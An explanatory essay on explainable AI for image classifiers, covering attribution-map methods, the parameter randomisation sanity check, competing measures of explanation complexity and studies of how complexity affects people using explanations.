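# Whether the complexity of an explanation shows how good it is

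## Attribution maps, explanation quality and the randomisation test

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to explain the outputs of models too complex for anyone to understand directly, especially neural networks. For networks that classify images, its most common product is the attribution map, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the model's output. In an image the features are pixels, so researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap the size of the image. Attribution maps are also called saliency maps or sensitivity maps.

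Different methods produce different maps for the same network and picture, and usually nobody knows what the correct map would be. Researchers therefore score maps by properties they can measure without one. One such property is complexity, a number computed from the explanation alone and meant to express how spread out or intricate it is. People often assume that a simpler explanation is better. Some also expect explanations to become noisier when random numbers replace a network's learned weights. If so, a rise in complexity would show that the explanation had depended on what the network learned.

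### How the methods work

A simple example is a classifier that scores a four-pixel image for the class "bird" by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adding the products.

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Weight times brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The score is 1. The weights form one possible attribution map, which assigns pixel 4 some importance because brightening it would raise the score. The products in the last column form another, which assigns pixel 4 zero importance because it is black and adds nothing to the current score. Both maps describe the model accurately.

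In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear model of this kind and extended the idea to deep networks. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The slopes of that function make up the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes. One backward pass computes the whole map. The gradient-times-input method multiplies each slope by the pixel's value, as in the last column of the table.

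A known defect of gradients is that they can be zero even when the input has changed the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 has raised the output from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline input (for images, usually a black one), averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is one half over a distance of 2, so x receives an attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to the difference in output between the input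 and the baseline.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reduces the speckle in gradient maps by adding random noise to the image, computing a map, repeating this about 50 times and averaging the results. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation to produce cleaner pictures. This method computes the gradient but also discards negative values each time the backward pass crosses a ReLU. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, until the shares reach the pixels. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse feature maps. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. A variant, Guided GradCAM, multiplies this coarse map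 by the one from Guided Backpropagation to recover fine detail.

### Why quality is hard to measure

Suppose a network labels a photograph "cabbage butterfly" and the attribution map highlights the leaf under the insect. Either the attribution method has gone wrong, or the network really does use the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues found this case in their own results and concluded that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a faulty method from a faulty model. Comparing the map with boxes people have drawn around the object does not help, because it would penalise a map for correctly showing that the background mattered.

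Noise in gradient maps raises the same doubt. Smilkov and colleagues point out that scattered bright pixels may accurately describe how the network decides, or may come from meaningless fluctuations of the derivative at very small scales. They favour the second explanation and show that the derivative for a single pixel varies widely between images that look identical to the eye, but they call their account a conjecture. They had no correct map to compare with, so they inspected 200 images and judged how coherent the maps looked. Judging maps this way assumes that a faithful map would look coherent.

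It helps to distinguish four properties of an explanation. Faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. Usefulness is whether it helps a person do something, such as predict the model's next answer or notice its mistakes. Robustness is how little it changes when the input changes slightly. Complexity, as above, depends only on the explanation, so it can be computed without the model or a reader. The literature does not always keep these properties separate. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, describe complexity tests as favouring "sparse and easily understandable explanations", but a formula can establish only that a map is sparse. Finding out whether people understand the map requires a study with people.

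Faithfulness and usefulness can also conflict. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) observe in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that, in medical imaging, a heatmap over a lesion may look right to a clinician even though altering the highlighted region hardly changes the prediction. If the model relies on some irrelevant quirk of the scans, a faithful map has no clinical use.

### Tests that remove pixels

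The most common way to test faithfulness is to damage the image. If a map is faithful, destroying the pixels with the highest scores should lower the network's confidence faster than destroying pixels at random. In a deletion test, the researcher removes pixels in order of score, highest first, and measures the area under the confidence curve, where a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

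A picture with holes in it is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's confidence may fall for that reason alone, whatever the holes cover. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out this weakness of such tests in 2017, and it was partly why they turned from experiments to axioms. Others have tried to fix the test. Poolpol and colleagues recount that Hooker and others retrained the network on the damaged images and found that several attribution methods performed close to a random ranking of the pixels. A later procedure called ROAD fills the holes with values closer to those of ordinary images, and Binder and colleagues fill them from a blurred copy of the same picture.

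An experiment on breast MRI by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much the filling affects deletion scores. They took six class-specific ways of making maps for a transformer network that sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and scored each by deletion on 116 test scans. With black patches as filling, a random order of removal scored 0.355 and the six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so by this test the maps were almost no better than random. The researchers then kept the same model and maps but made the network skip the removed patches in its internal computation. The random order now scored 0.512 and the six methods between 0.336 and 0.417. The two best methods also swapped places, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the swap is weak evidence that the ranking depends on the filling. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, and the ranking may not hold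 for a more accurate one.

### The randomisation test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) at Google Brain kept the image the same and replaced the model's weights with random numbers. They reasoned that a network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that stays the same after the replacement cannot depend on what the network learned. They compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that draws sharp outlines around the object in a photograph without using any model. Its output looked like several popular attribution maps.

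Later authors call the procedure the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, or MPRT. The researcher computes a method's map for the trained network, redraws the weights of the output layer at random, and computes the map again. This is repeated down the network, one block of layers at a time, until nothing learned remains. In a second version, only one layer is random at a time. Adebayo and colleagues compared each new map with the original in several ways. They used Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance, on both the signed scores and their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images are from the means, variances and covariance of matching patches. Finally, they correlated histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of edges. Their main network was Inception v3,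 a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, and they added smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

Randomising the networks changed the gradient maps but hardly changed those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, in any network and however much of it was random. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. Maps of absolute values stayed similar to the originals, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised, but with signs the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The group counted GradCAM among the methods that pass, although on Inception v3 its SSIM scores were among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed. From the beginning, then, the verdict on a method depended on how similarity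 was measured.

A companion test shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights. The group trained networks on the shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. Gradient maps again changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

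The paper also explains why an outline can survive randomisation. Gradient times input multiplies a random factor by the picture, so the picture shows through, especially where the background is zero. Convolution, in which a network slides a small filter across the image, has a similar effect even without the multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum. There the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring filter outputs are positive. That pattern, and therefore the gradient, stays the same across an even surface and changes at an edge, so even a random filter produces an outline of the edges. A linear model's gradient map is its weights, so random weights give white noise. In these two toy cases, whether randomisation produced noise or an outline depended on the architecture.

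### Signs, tasks and a conflict between tests

*Sanity Checks* grew out of a workshop paper from the same year, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which used only absolute values and reported that random networks give maps much like those of trained ones. In a reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for Integrated Gradients on MNIST to the inclusion of black pixels and the use of absolute values. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero in any network, and nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black. When signs are ignored, these zeros tie for last place in both maps and push the rank correlation towards 1. Counting only the non-black pixels lowered the correlation to about 0.4, close to the 0.424 they found in a simulation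 with two random vectors multiplied by the same image. Keeping the signs, with all pixels counted, lowered it to 0. They examined one method on one data set and did not claim to have shown that the maps are trustworthy. *Sanity Checks*, which followed their note, reports correlations both with and without signs.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of pictures. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network and a random one might both respond to the digit, and a map of the digit would then be correct for both, so the similarity of the two maps could not be used to judge the method. They called this confounding and built tasks in which the trained network has to use something that a random one would not single out. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify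 the addition and another to identify the digit, both to 99 per cent accuracy. In another, they put together two small ImageNet pictures, only one of which determined the label. They knew the correct map in each case because they had designed the task around it. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object each time, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

A method that ignored the model could not have done this on any task, so the strict reading of the 2018 result, that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, is wrong. The new evidence consists of example maps for two methods on small custom tasks. It does not affect the observation that maps for ordinary ImageNet photographs barely change when the weights are randomised. Yona and Greenfeld concluded more broadly that sensitivity to the weights is fair to require but too weak a condition for choosing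 among methods.

When Binder and colleagues ran the randomisation test and a pixel-removal test on the same methods, the two rankings were close to reversed. Guided Backpropagation did badly under randomisation, yet it and several variants of LRP clearly beat gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the highly scored regions. They argue that this is partly because SSIM rewards noisy maps. Both tests are artificial, since one uses degraded images and the other randomised weights, so the conflict alone doesn't show which ranking to believe. Researchers still use the original form of the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports low rank correlation after randomisation as evidence that its maps show what the model uses.

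### Three claims about complexity

The 2018 test required only that a map change. Some later papers ask for more. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) states the requirement as one that explanations "should degrade" as the weights become random, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, score a method by how much the complexity of its maps rises. With that step complexity became a measure of faithfulness, and it is easy to run together three claims that need separate evidence:

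1. Of two explanations of one model, the simpler is the more faithful.
2. Complexity should rise when the model is randomised, and the size of the rise measures faithfulness.
3. Simpler explanations are easier for people to use.

Testing claim 1 requires comparing two maps of a single network and independently checking what the network computes. Claim 2 is about one method applied to two networks, and it could hold even if the method's maps were intricate for both. Testing claim 3 requires human subjects. A method that always highlighted only the centre pixel of the picture would produce maps that were as simple as possible and easy to read, but they would be the same for every network, trained or random.

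## How complexity is measured, and where the measures disagree

All three claims depend on a measure of complexity, which researchers compute in several ways. Some formulas measure how evenly the total attribution is spread across the pixels, and others measure how much the pixels' scores vary. A map that gives every pixel the same score therefore has the highest possible complexity by the first kind of formula and the lowest possible by the second.

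### Contribution entropy

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined complexity as the entropy of the features' shares of the total attribution. For n features with attributions a₁ to aₙ, the share of feature i is its absolute attribution divided by the sum of all the absolute attributions:

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

The contribution entropy is then

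H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a feature with no attribution adds nothing.

Entropy here measures how uncertain we would be about which pixel a randomly chosen unit of attribution belongs to. If one pixel holds everything, H is 0. If all n pixels hold equal shares, H reaches its maximum, ln n. Raising e to the power H gives the number of pixels with equal shares that would have the same entropy, which is often easier to picture. In the four-pixel bird classifier described earlier, the map of weight times brightness was (2, −1, 0, 0). The shares are 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0, so H is 0.64, about the same as an even split between 1.9 pixels. The formula also works for shares spread over other things, such as the tokens of a text.

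Bhatt and colleagues defined faithfulness with a separate formula, and they noted that equal attributions count as complex even when they are faithful. They also gave an example in which averaging two explanations raises complexity. For a model with two features, one method returns (−1, 0) and another returns (0, 1). Each explanation has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two features. To avoid this, they wrote algorithms that search for a combination of the explanations with lower entropy.

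The maximum of H grows with the number of features, from 0.69 for two to 10.82 for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports the scores without rescaling them, while *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark of explanation methods, rescales them to run from 0 to 1. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that read documents such as forms and receipts, also uses a 0 to 1 scale, dividing H by its maximum.

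Entropy still depends on resolution after it is divided by its maximum. If a 10 by 10 map with one lit pixel is enlarged to 20 by 20 by copying each pixel into a block of four, the picture looks the same, but the rescaled entropy rises from 0 to ln 4 / ln 400, or 0.23. This affects methods like GradCAM that compute a coarse map and then enlarge it. Saifullah and colleagues point out that methods working on whole segments of the input tend to score lower on complexity than methods working on single features. They therefore added up the attributions within each word or image patch before scoring any method. That makes the comparison fairer, but positive and negative attributions within a group can cancel, so the score also depends on how the researcher draws the groups.

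### The Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally a population shares its wealth. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied it to attribution maps. One sorts the absolute attributions from smallest to largest, c₁ to cₙ, writes C for their sum, and computes

G = 1 − 2 × [sum over k from 1 to n of (cₖ / C) × (n − k + ½) / n]

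The second factor is close to 1 for the smallest value and close to 0 for the largest. G is therefore 0 when all the values are equal and 1 − 1/n when only one pixel is nonzero. Unlike high entropy, a high Gini index means a simple map. Enlarging a map by copying its pixels does not change G.

Chalasani and colleagues used the index to compare networks trained in the usual way with networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. The adversarially trained networks had sparser Integrated Gradients maps. The complexity of an explanation can therefore change with the network even when the attribution method stays the same.

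A cruder alternative is to count the features with any attribution, which Nguyen and Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, list as a measure of complexity. Each of these features counts equally, whether its attribution is tiny or large. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies the small image changes that fool a classifier, rather than explanations. To describe those changes, it rejects the count and uses the Gini index and another sparsity score, the Hoyer measure.

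Saifullah and colleagues include a version of the count with a threshold, which is the fraction of features whose share of the attribution exceeds 0.001. If 1,000 or more features share the attribution equally, none of them exceeds the threshold, so the map gets a score of 0, the simplest possible, while contribution entropy gives the same map its maximum complexity score.

### Histogram entropy

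Hedström and colleagues needed a complexity measure for eMPRT, their test of how much complexity rises when a network's weights become random. Hedström and colleagues sort the attribution values into B bins, count the pixels in each, and divide each count by the total number of pixels to get p₁ to p_B. The histogram entropy is

ξ = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_B ln p_B)

with a maximum of ln B. The formula looks like the one for contribution entropy, but the probabilities mean something else. Here p is the chance that a randomly chosen pixel has a value in a given range, so ξ expresses how hard it would be to guess a pixel's value. It carries no information about how the total is shared.

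The group set the number of bins, B, to 100 because that worked well across their tasks. They also tried choosing it with Scott's rule and the Freedman-Diaconis rule, but got inconsistent results. The advantages they list for histogram entropy include that it keeps the signs of the attributions and needs no separate normalisation step.

Their paper does not state what range the bins cover, but the remark about normalisation suggests that they stretch from the lowest value in each map to the highest. Doubling every attribution would then not change the score, whereas with fixed bins it would move pixels into different bins and could change the score. The calculations below assume 100 equal bins from minimum to maximum, and other choices would give different numbers.

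### The measures on maps of 100 pixels

The table gives the three scores for six maps of 10 by 10 pixels. All the figures follow from the definitions, and none comes from an experiment.

| Map | Contribution entropy | Histogram entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: every pixel has the same positive value | 4.61 (maximum) | 0 | 0 |
| One lit pixel, the rest zero | 0 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Ramp: values 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 | 4.42 | 4.61 (maximum) | 0.33 |
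| Ramp with its top value raised from 100 to 10,000 | 2.09 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| One pixel with half the attribution, the other 99 sharing the rest equally | 2.99 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| 25 equal pixels, the rest zero | 3.22 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The constant map has the highest possible contribution entropy and the lowest possible histogram entropy. Every pixel holds one hundredth of the attribution, so the contribution entropy is ln 100, or 4.61. But all the pixels fall into the same bin, so there is no uncertainty about their values and the histogram entropy is 0. By the Gini index, as by contribution entropy, the map is as far from sparse as it can be.

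This could reverse the result of a test based on rising complexity. Suppose a method gives only one pixel a nonzero score when the network is trained, but gives every pixel the same score when the network's weights are randomized. Contribution entropy would rise from 0 to its maximum, while histogram entropy would fall from 0.06 to 0.

The two entropies nearly agree on the ramp. Its contribution entropy equals that of an even split among about 83 pixels, because the dim pixels hold little of the total. Its histogram entropy is the highest possible, because each of the 100 values falls into its own bin. Raising only the top value to 10,000 widens the bins so much that the other 99 pixels all fall into the lowest one, and the histogram entropy drops to 0.06, the same as for a single lit pixel. The contribution entropy drops only to 2.09, because the bright pixel holds about two thirds of the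 attribution and the others share the remaining third.

Contribution entropy and the Gini index both depend only on the shares, but they can also disagree. The map with one dominant pixel is simpler than the map with 25 equal pixels by contribution entropy (2.99 against 3.22), but more complex by the Gini index because it is less sparse (0.49 against 0.75). The dominant pixel lowers the entropy strongly, whereas the Gini index gives more weight to the 75 pixels in the other map that have no attribution. Both rankings are valid, because "simple" can mean that one pixel clearly stands out or that most of the picture is left out.

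### Why the order of the pixels does not matter

None of the three formulas uses pixel positions. Both entropies are sums, so the order of the values does not matter, and the Gini index sorts the values first. Shuffling the pixels of an attribution map therefore changes none of the three scores.

As a result, these measures cannot distinguish a compact object from scattered specks. Suppose one 10 by 10 map has a lit 4 by 4 block in the middle, and another has 16 lit pixels scattered so that no two touch. Both have a contribution entropy of 2.77, a histogram entropy of 0.44 and a Gini index of 0.84. Most people would call only the second map noisy. Smilkov and colleagues set out to remove this kind of scattered speckle from gradient maps.

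Other measures do depend on position. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between horizontally and vertically neighbouring pixels. If lit pixels have the value 1 and the specks stay away from the edges, the block has a total variation of 16, one for each pixel edge along its outline, and the specks have 64, four for each speck. For the ramp, laid out row by row like text on a page, the total is 990. Shuffling its pixels raises the total to about 6,060 on average but leaves the three scores in the table unchanged.

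The file size of a map saved as a compressed image is a similar measure. Formats such as PNG save space by predicting each pixel from its neighbours, so a smooth map produces a smaller file than the same map with its pixels shuffled. The size also depends on the format and on how the researcher converts attributions into shades of grey.

A third measure is high-frequency energy, which is how much of a map's variation lies in fine waves. A Fourier transform rewrites the map as a sum of waves, some spanning the whole picture and others alternating from one pixel to the next. A checkerboard has all its variation in the finest wave the grid can hold, while a map with its left half lit and its right half dark has most of its variation in the broadest wave. The two maps have the same number of lit pixels, so both entropies and the Gini index give them the same score.

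Position-sensitive measures also have weaknesses. Total variation doubles when every attribution doubles, so it needs normalising, and high-frequency energy needs a cut-off between coarse and fine detail. A high score on any of these measures does not show that the map is wrong.

### Noise can have low histogram entropy

Even when the arrangement of a map is completely random, its histogram entropy need not be high. Suppose an attribution map of 224 by 224 pixels consists of Gaussian noise, meaning that each pixel is an independent draw from a bell curve. For narrow bins, the entropy of such values is roughly

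½ ln(2πe) − ln w

where w is the bin width in standard deviations. Among 50,176 draws, the lowest and the highest typically lie about 8.5 standard deviations apart, so each of the 100 bins is about 0.085 wide. The entropy is then 1.42 + 2.47, or about 3.9. A smooth ramp across a map of the same size has an entropy of 4.61, because it fills every bin equally. The noise scores lower because most of its values crowd into the middle bins and the outer ones stay nearly empty.

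Noise with more extreme values scores even lower. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the bell curve, scores about 3.2 by the same calculation. Only noise that takes every value in its range equally often comes close to the maximum.

Hedström and colleagues compared real methods against random maps made of uniform noise, whose score they describe as the theoretical limit of randomness. With 100 bins, the limit is 4.60. A method whose maps turned into pure Gaussian noise after randomisation would score well below it, even though the maps would retain nothing of the picture or the trained network. The gap between a method's score and the limit therefore partly reflects the shape of its histogram.

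The other two measures also wrongly rank the smooth ramp as more complex than Gaussian noise. On a map of this size, the noise has a contribution entropy of 10.54, which is 97 per cent of the maximum, but the ramp scores slightly higher at 10.63. The Gini index, which is lower for more complex maps, is 0.41 for the noise and 0.33 for the ramp.

### Effective complexity

The measures described so far can be computed from the map alone, but effective complexity, which Nguyen and Martínez introduced, also requires running the model. They wanted to know how many features an explanation could leave out because those features, alone or in combination, have little effect on the output.

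To compute it, one ranks the features by absolute attribution and keeps the top k at their actual values while the others vary. The expected loss then expresses how far the output strays from the original. Effective complexity is

k* = the smallest k for which the expected loss is below ε

where ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. A low k* means that the highest-ranked features are enough to hold the output roughly in place.

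The bird classifier shows why consulting the model matters, because effective complexity rates the accurate map as simpler than a false one, while the measures that ignore the model do the reverse. The classifier's output was 1, and the accurate map (2, −1, 0, 0) ranks pixels 1 and 2 highest. If black replaces every pixel except pixel 1, the output becomes 2. If pixels 1 and 2 both stay, the output is 1 again, so with a small tolerance the effective complexity k* is 2. Suppose a false map gives all the attribution to pixel 3, whose weight is zero. Its contribution entropy is 0, against 0.64 for the accurate map. But keeping pixel 3 alone gives an output of 0, and even if the remaining pixels, which are tied, are added in the most favourable order, k* is 3.

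If complexity is a number computed from the explanation alone, then effective complexity is not purely a complexity measure. It also depends on whether the map ranks the right features highest, which is part of faithfulness, and on how many features the model uses. If the model relies on hundreds of pixels, effective complexity will be high even for a perfect ranking. Shuffling a map would usually change its effective complexity too, but only because the scores would then belong to the wrong pixels, not because the map would be spatially disordered.

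The procedure replaces features, so its result may depend on the replacement, as in pixel-removal tests. To limit this, Saifullah and colleagues tested several neutral values for text, position and images and chose those that disturbed the models least. They then replaced features from the lowest-ranked upwards until the squared relative change in the output passed 0.1, a shift of about 32 per cent, and recorded the fraction of features still in place. Tests that remove features in order took about three seconds per document in single-label classification, because each step needs another run of the model.

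### How far the measures agree in practice

Saifullah and colleagues compared four of these measures on real models: rescaled contribution entropy, the Gini index, the count with a threshold, and effective complexity. They applied 13 attribution methods to four transformer models on eight data sets, covering document classification, labelling words in forms and receipts, and question answering. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings produced by each pair of measures.

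The three measures that don't use the model correlated only moderately, at about 0.54 to 0.66, even though all three use the same shares. Changing the formula could therefore easily change which of two methods looks simpler. Effective complexity had only a very weak correlation with contribution entropy and the Gini index, and none with the thresholded count. Saifullah and colleagues expected this, because effective complexity uses altered inputs and the others use only the finished explanation. The pattern was largely the same within each type of task.

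Many of the differences in rank were also statistically uncertain. On the Gini index, the great majority of the methods did not differ significantly, even though their average ranks were far apart. A method's place in such a ranking is therefore weak evidence that it gives simpler maps than another method.

A low complexity score may reflect a method's settings more than anything about the network. In this benchmark, LIME was among the methods with the lowest complexity and KernelSHAP had the highest overall. Both fit a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and both had only 200 copies for inputs with hundreds or thousands of features, which Saifullah and colleagues consider too few for reliable estimates. However, LIME fits its model with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero, which probably accounts for much of its low complexity.

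The benchmark did not include histogram entropy, so its results do not show how often the two entropies disagree on the maps of real networks.

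## The case for preferring simple explanations, and what studies with people show

Researchers who prefer simple explanations argue mainly that people can take in only so much information at once, and that an attribution map that gives every pixel some importance may contain a lot of noise. According to research on adversarial training, networks trained to resist attack also have sparser maps.

### Limits on what people can take in

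Bhatt and colleagues argue that an explanation should use few features because people cannot process much information at once. They concede that an explanation using every feature may be faithful to the model, but they expect users to find it too hard to understand, especially when there are many features. In their account, low complexity makes an explanation easier to read but is not evidence that it is correct.

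Chalasani and colleagues give the example of a loan decision, which customers, data scientists and regulators want to understand in simple terms. Suppose the model uses 40 facts about each applicant. If three facts account for 90 per cent of the attribution, the lender can name those three and leave out little. If each of the 40 has an equal share, a list of three covers only 7.5 per cent of the attribution.

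Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. But one item can combine several smaller ones. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember individually but easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

Viewers group pixels in much the same way. A viewer sees a highlighted bird's head as one object, but contribution entropy treats it as a set of separate pixels, of which there may be 2,000. Miller's argument supports explanations with few recognisable parts, and the entropy and Gini formulas only roughly measure how few there are.

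Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation*, found a similar gap when they surveyed the formulas in use. They define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but the formulas measure some form of size. They also note that the best length depends on the reader. A loan applicant may need a short list of things to change, while a scientist studying protein interactions may accept a long list with some false entries, because she can discard those herself but could miss a discovery if an entry were left out.

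Researchers still often judge explanations by their sparsity. The document benchmark by Saifullah and colleagues and the study of explainability metrics for tabular data, both from 2026, score explanation methods on complexity.

### Noise in attribution maps

A simple map may also be more accurate, because some of the detail in a complex one may be noise. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the speckle in gradient maps came from meaningless fluctuations in the derivative. Bhatt and colleagues likewise write that many gradient-based methods fit to noise, citing an experiment by Hooker and others.

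Even weak noise can greatly increase contribution entropy. Suppose a network uses only 10 of 100 pixels, and a correct map gives each of them an attribution of 1. The contribution entropy of this even split among 10 pixels is 2.30. If noise then gives each of the other 90 pixels an attribution of 0.1, those pixels together hold 47 per cent of the total. The entropy rises to 4.04, the same as for an even split among about 57 pixels. The simpler map is the correct one here, and a reader of the noisy map would have trouble seeing which pixels mattered.

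However, a network that makes slight use of the other 90 pixels would have the same diffuse map and the same entropy score, and its map would be correct.

Reducing an explanation's error can increase its complexity. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the average of several explanations is never further from the correct explanation than the individual explanations are on average. This is a reason to average explanations when their errors are noise. But averaging can raise entropy, as in their two-feature example. If the model in that example relied equally on both features, the average would be more accurate than either original explanation, but also more complex.

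### Sparser maps from adversarial training

Chalasani and colleagues connected sparse explanations with a desirable property of the network itself, its resistance to small malicious changes in the input. They started with networks of a single layer, whose output depends on a weighted sum of the features. In adversarial training, an imagined attacker may change each feature by up to a small amount ε. The attacker's best choice is to move every feature by the full ε in whichever direction hurts most, and the training loss then becomes

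loss = g(ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − y(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

where x₁ to xₙ are the features, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, y is +1 or −1 depending on the correct class, and g is a function that rises as the network's answer gets worse.

The first term in the formula penalizes each weight in proportion to its size. A large weight reduces the loss only if its feature is associated with the correct class strongly enough to outweigh that penalty. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, a training step on average shrinks the weights of a group of features when the group's association with the class is weaker than ε. One assumption is that the group is independent of the other features once the class is known. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so many weak features can keep sizeable weights.

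Sparse weights in turn produce sparse attribution maps. In a one-layer network, Integrated Gradients gives each feature an attribution proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so a feature with zero weight gets none.

The group also proved a result about robustness, which they call stability. For a one-layer network, adding a penalty for unstable Integrated Gradients attributions to the ordinary training loss gives exactly the adversarial training loss. The proof does not cover deep networks, and their reported experiments measured sparseness, not stability.

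The experiments used convolutional networks trained on three sets of images and logistic regression models trained on two sets of tabular data, one about mushrooms and one about spam email. They compared adversarial training with L1 regularisation, which penalises the total size of the weights during ordinary training. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index of the Integrated Gradients maps, and how much it lowered accuracy, relative to ordinary training.

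| Data set | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost, adversarial | Gini gain, L1 | Accuracy lost, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all five data sets. L1 regularisation did about as well on the tabular data but much worse on the images, so the sparser maps in deep networks may not come from sparser weights. A second attribution method, DeepSHAP, gave similar gains of 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST.

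*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) reports a related effect using another measure of size, the number of pixels in a formal explanation. Holding these pixels fixed provably keeps the network's answer the same as long as the other pixels change only within set limits. An adversarially trained MNIST network tended to have smaller formal explanations than a normally trained one, as expected, because a network that resists small changes needs fewer pixels held fixed.

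These results come from comparing explanations of different networks. In the one-layer case, the diffuse map of the ordinary network correctly shows that the network gives weight to many weak features. A lender who wants short, honest explanations therefore has a reason to train a different model, often with a modest loss of accuracy. The results give no reason to prefer the sparser of two maps of the same model. Chalasani and colleagues also call sparse explanations "human-friendly", but did not test them on people.

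### How complexity affects speed and accuracy

People might like a simple explanation better, answer questions faster with it, predict the model's outputs more accurately, or notice more of the model's mistakes. A simple explanation can have one of these benefits without the others.

Lage and colleagues measured how quickly and accurately people used written rules, and how difficult they found the task. They told participants that a machine learning system had worked out which foods some aliens preferred or, in another version, which medicines suited them. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the explanation. Each explanation was a set of rules, for instance that an alien who is calm on a rainy day should get dairy products or vegetables. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or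 decide whether changing one fact would change the answer.

The group recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any question. In some experiments they varied the length of the rule list from two to ten lines and the number of terms in each rule's output from two to five. In others they varied the number of newly defined concepts from one to five, and how often the same condition recurred.

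New concepts slowed people down most, adding about six seconds each in both versions of the task. Each further line added only about one second, and this effect was statistically significant in just one version. Repeating conditions had no clear effect. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when it was written out inside the rules, although one might expect breaking up long rules to help.

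None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why complexity slowed participants down instead of causing more mistakes. The participants had also already shown that they could do the task, so complex rules might still cause more mistakes among other people or under time pressure.

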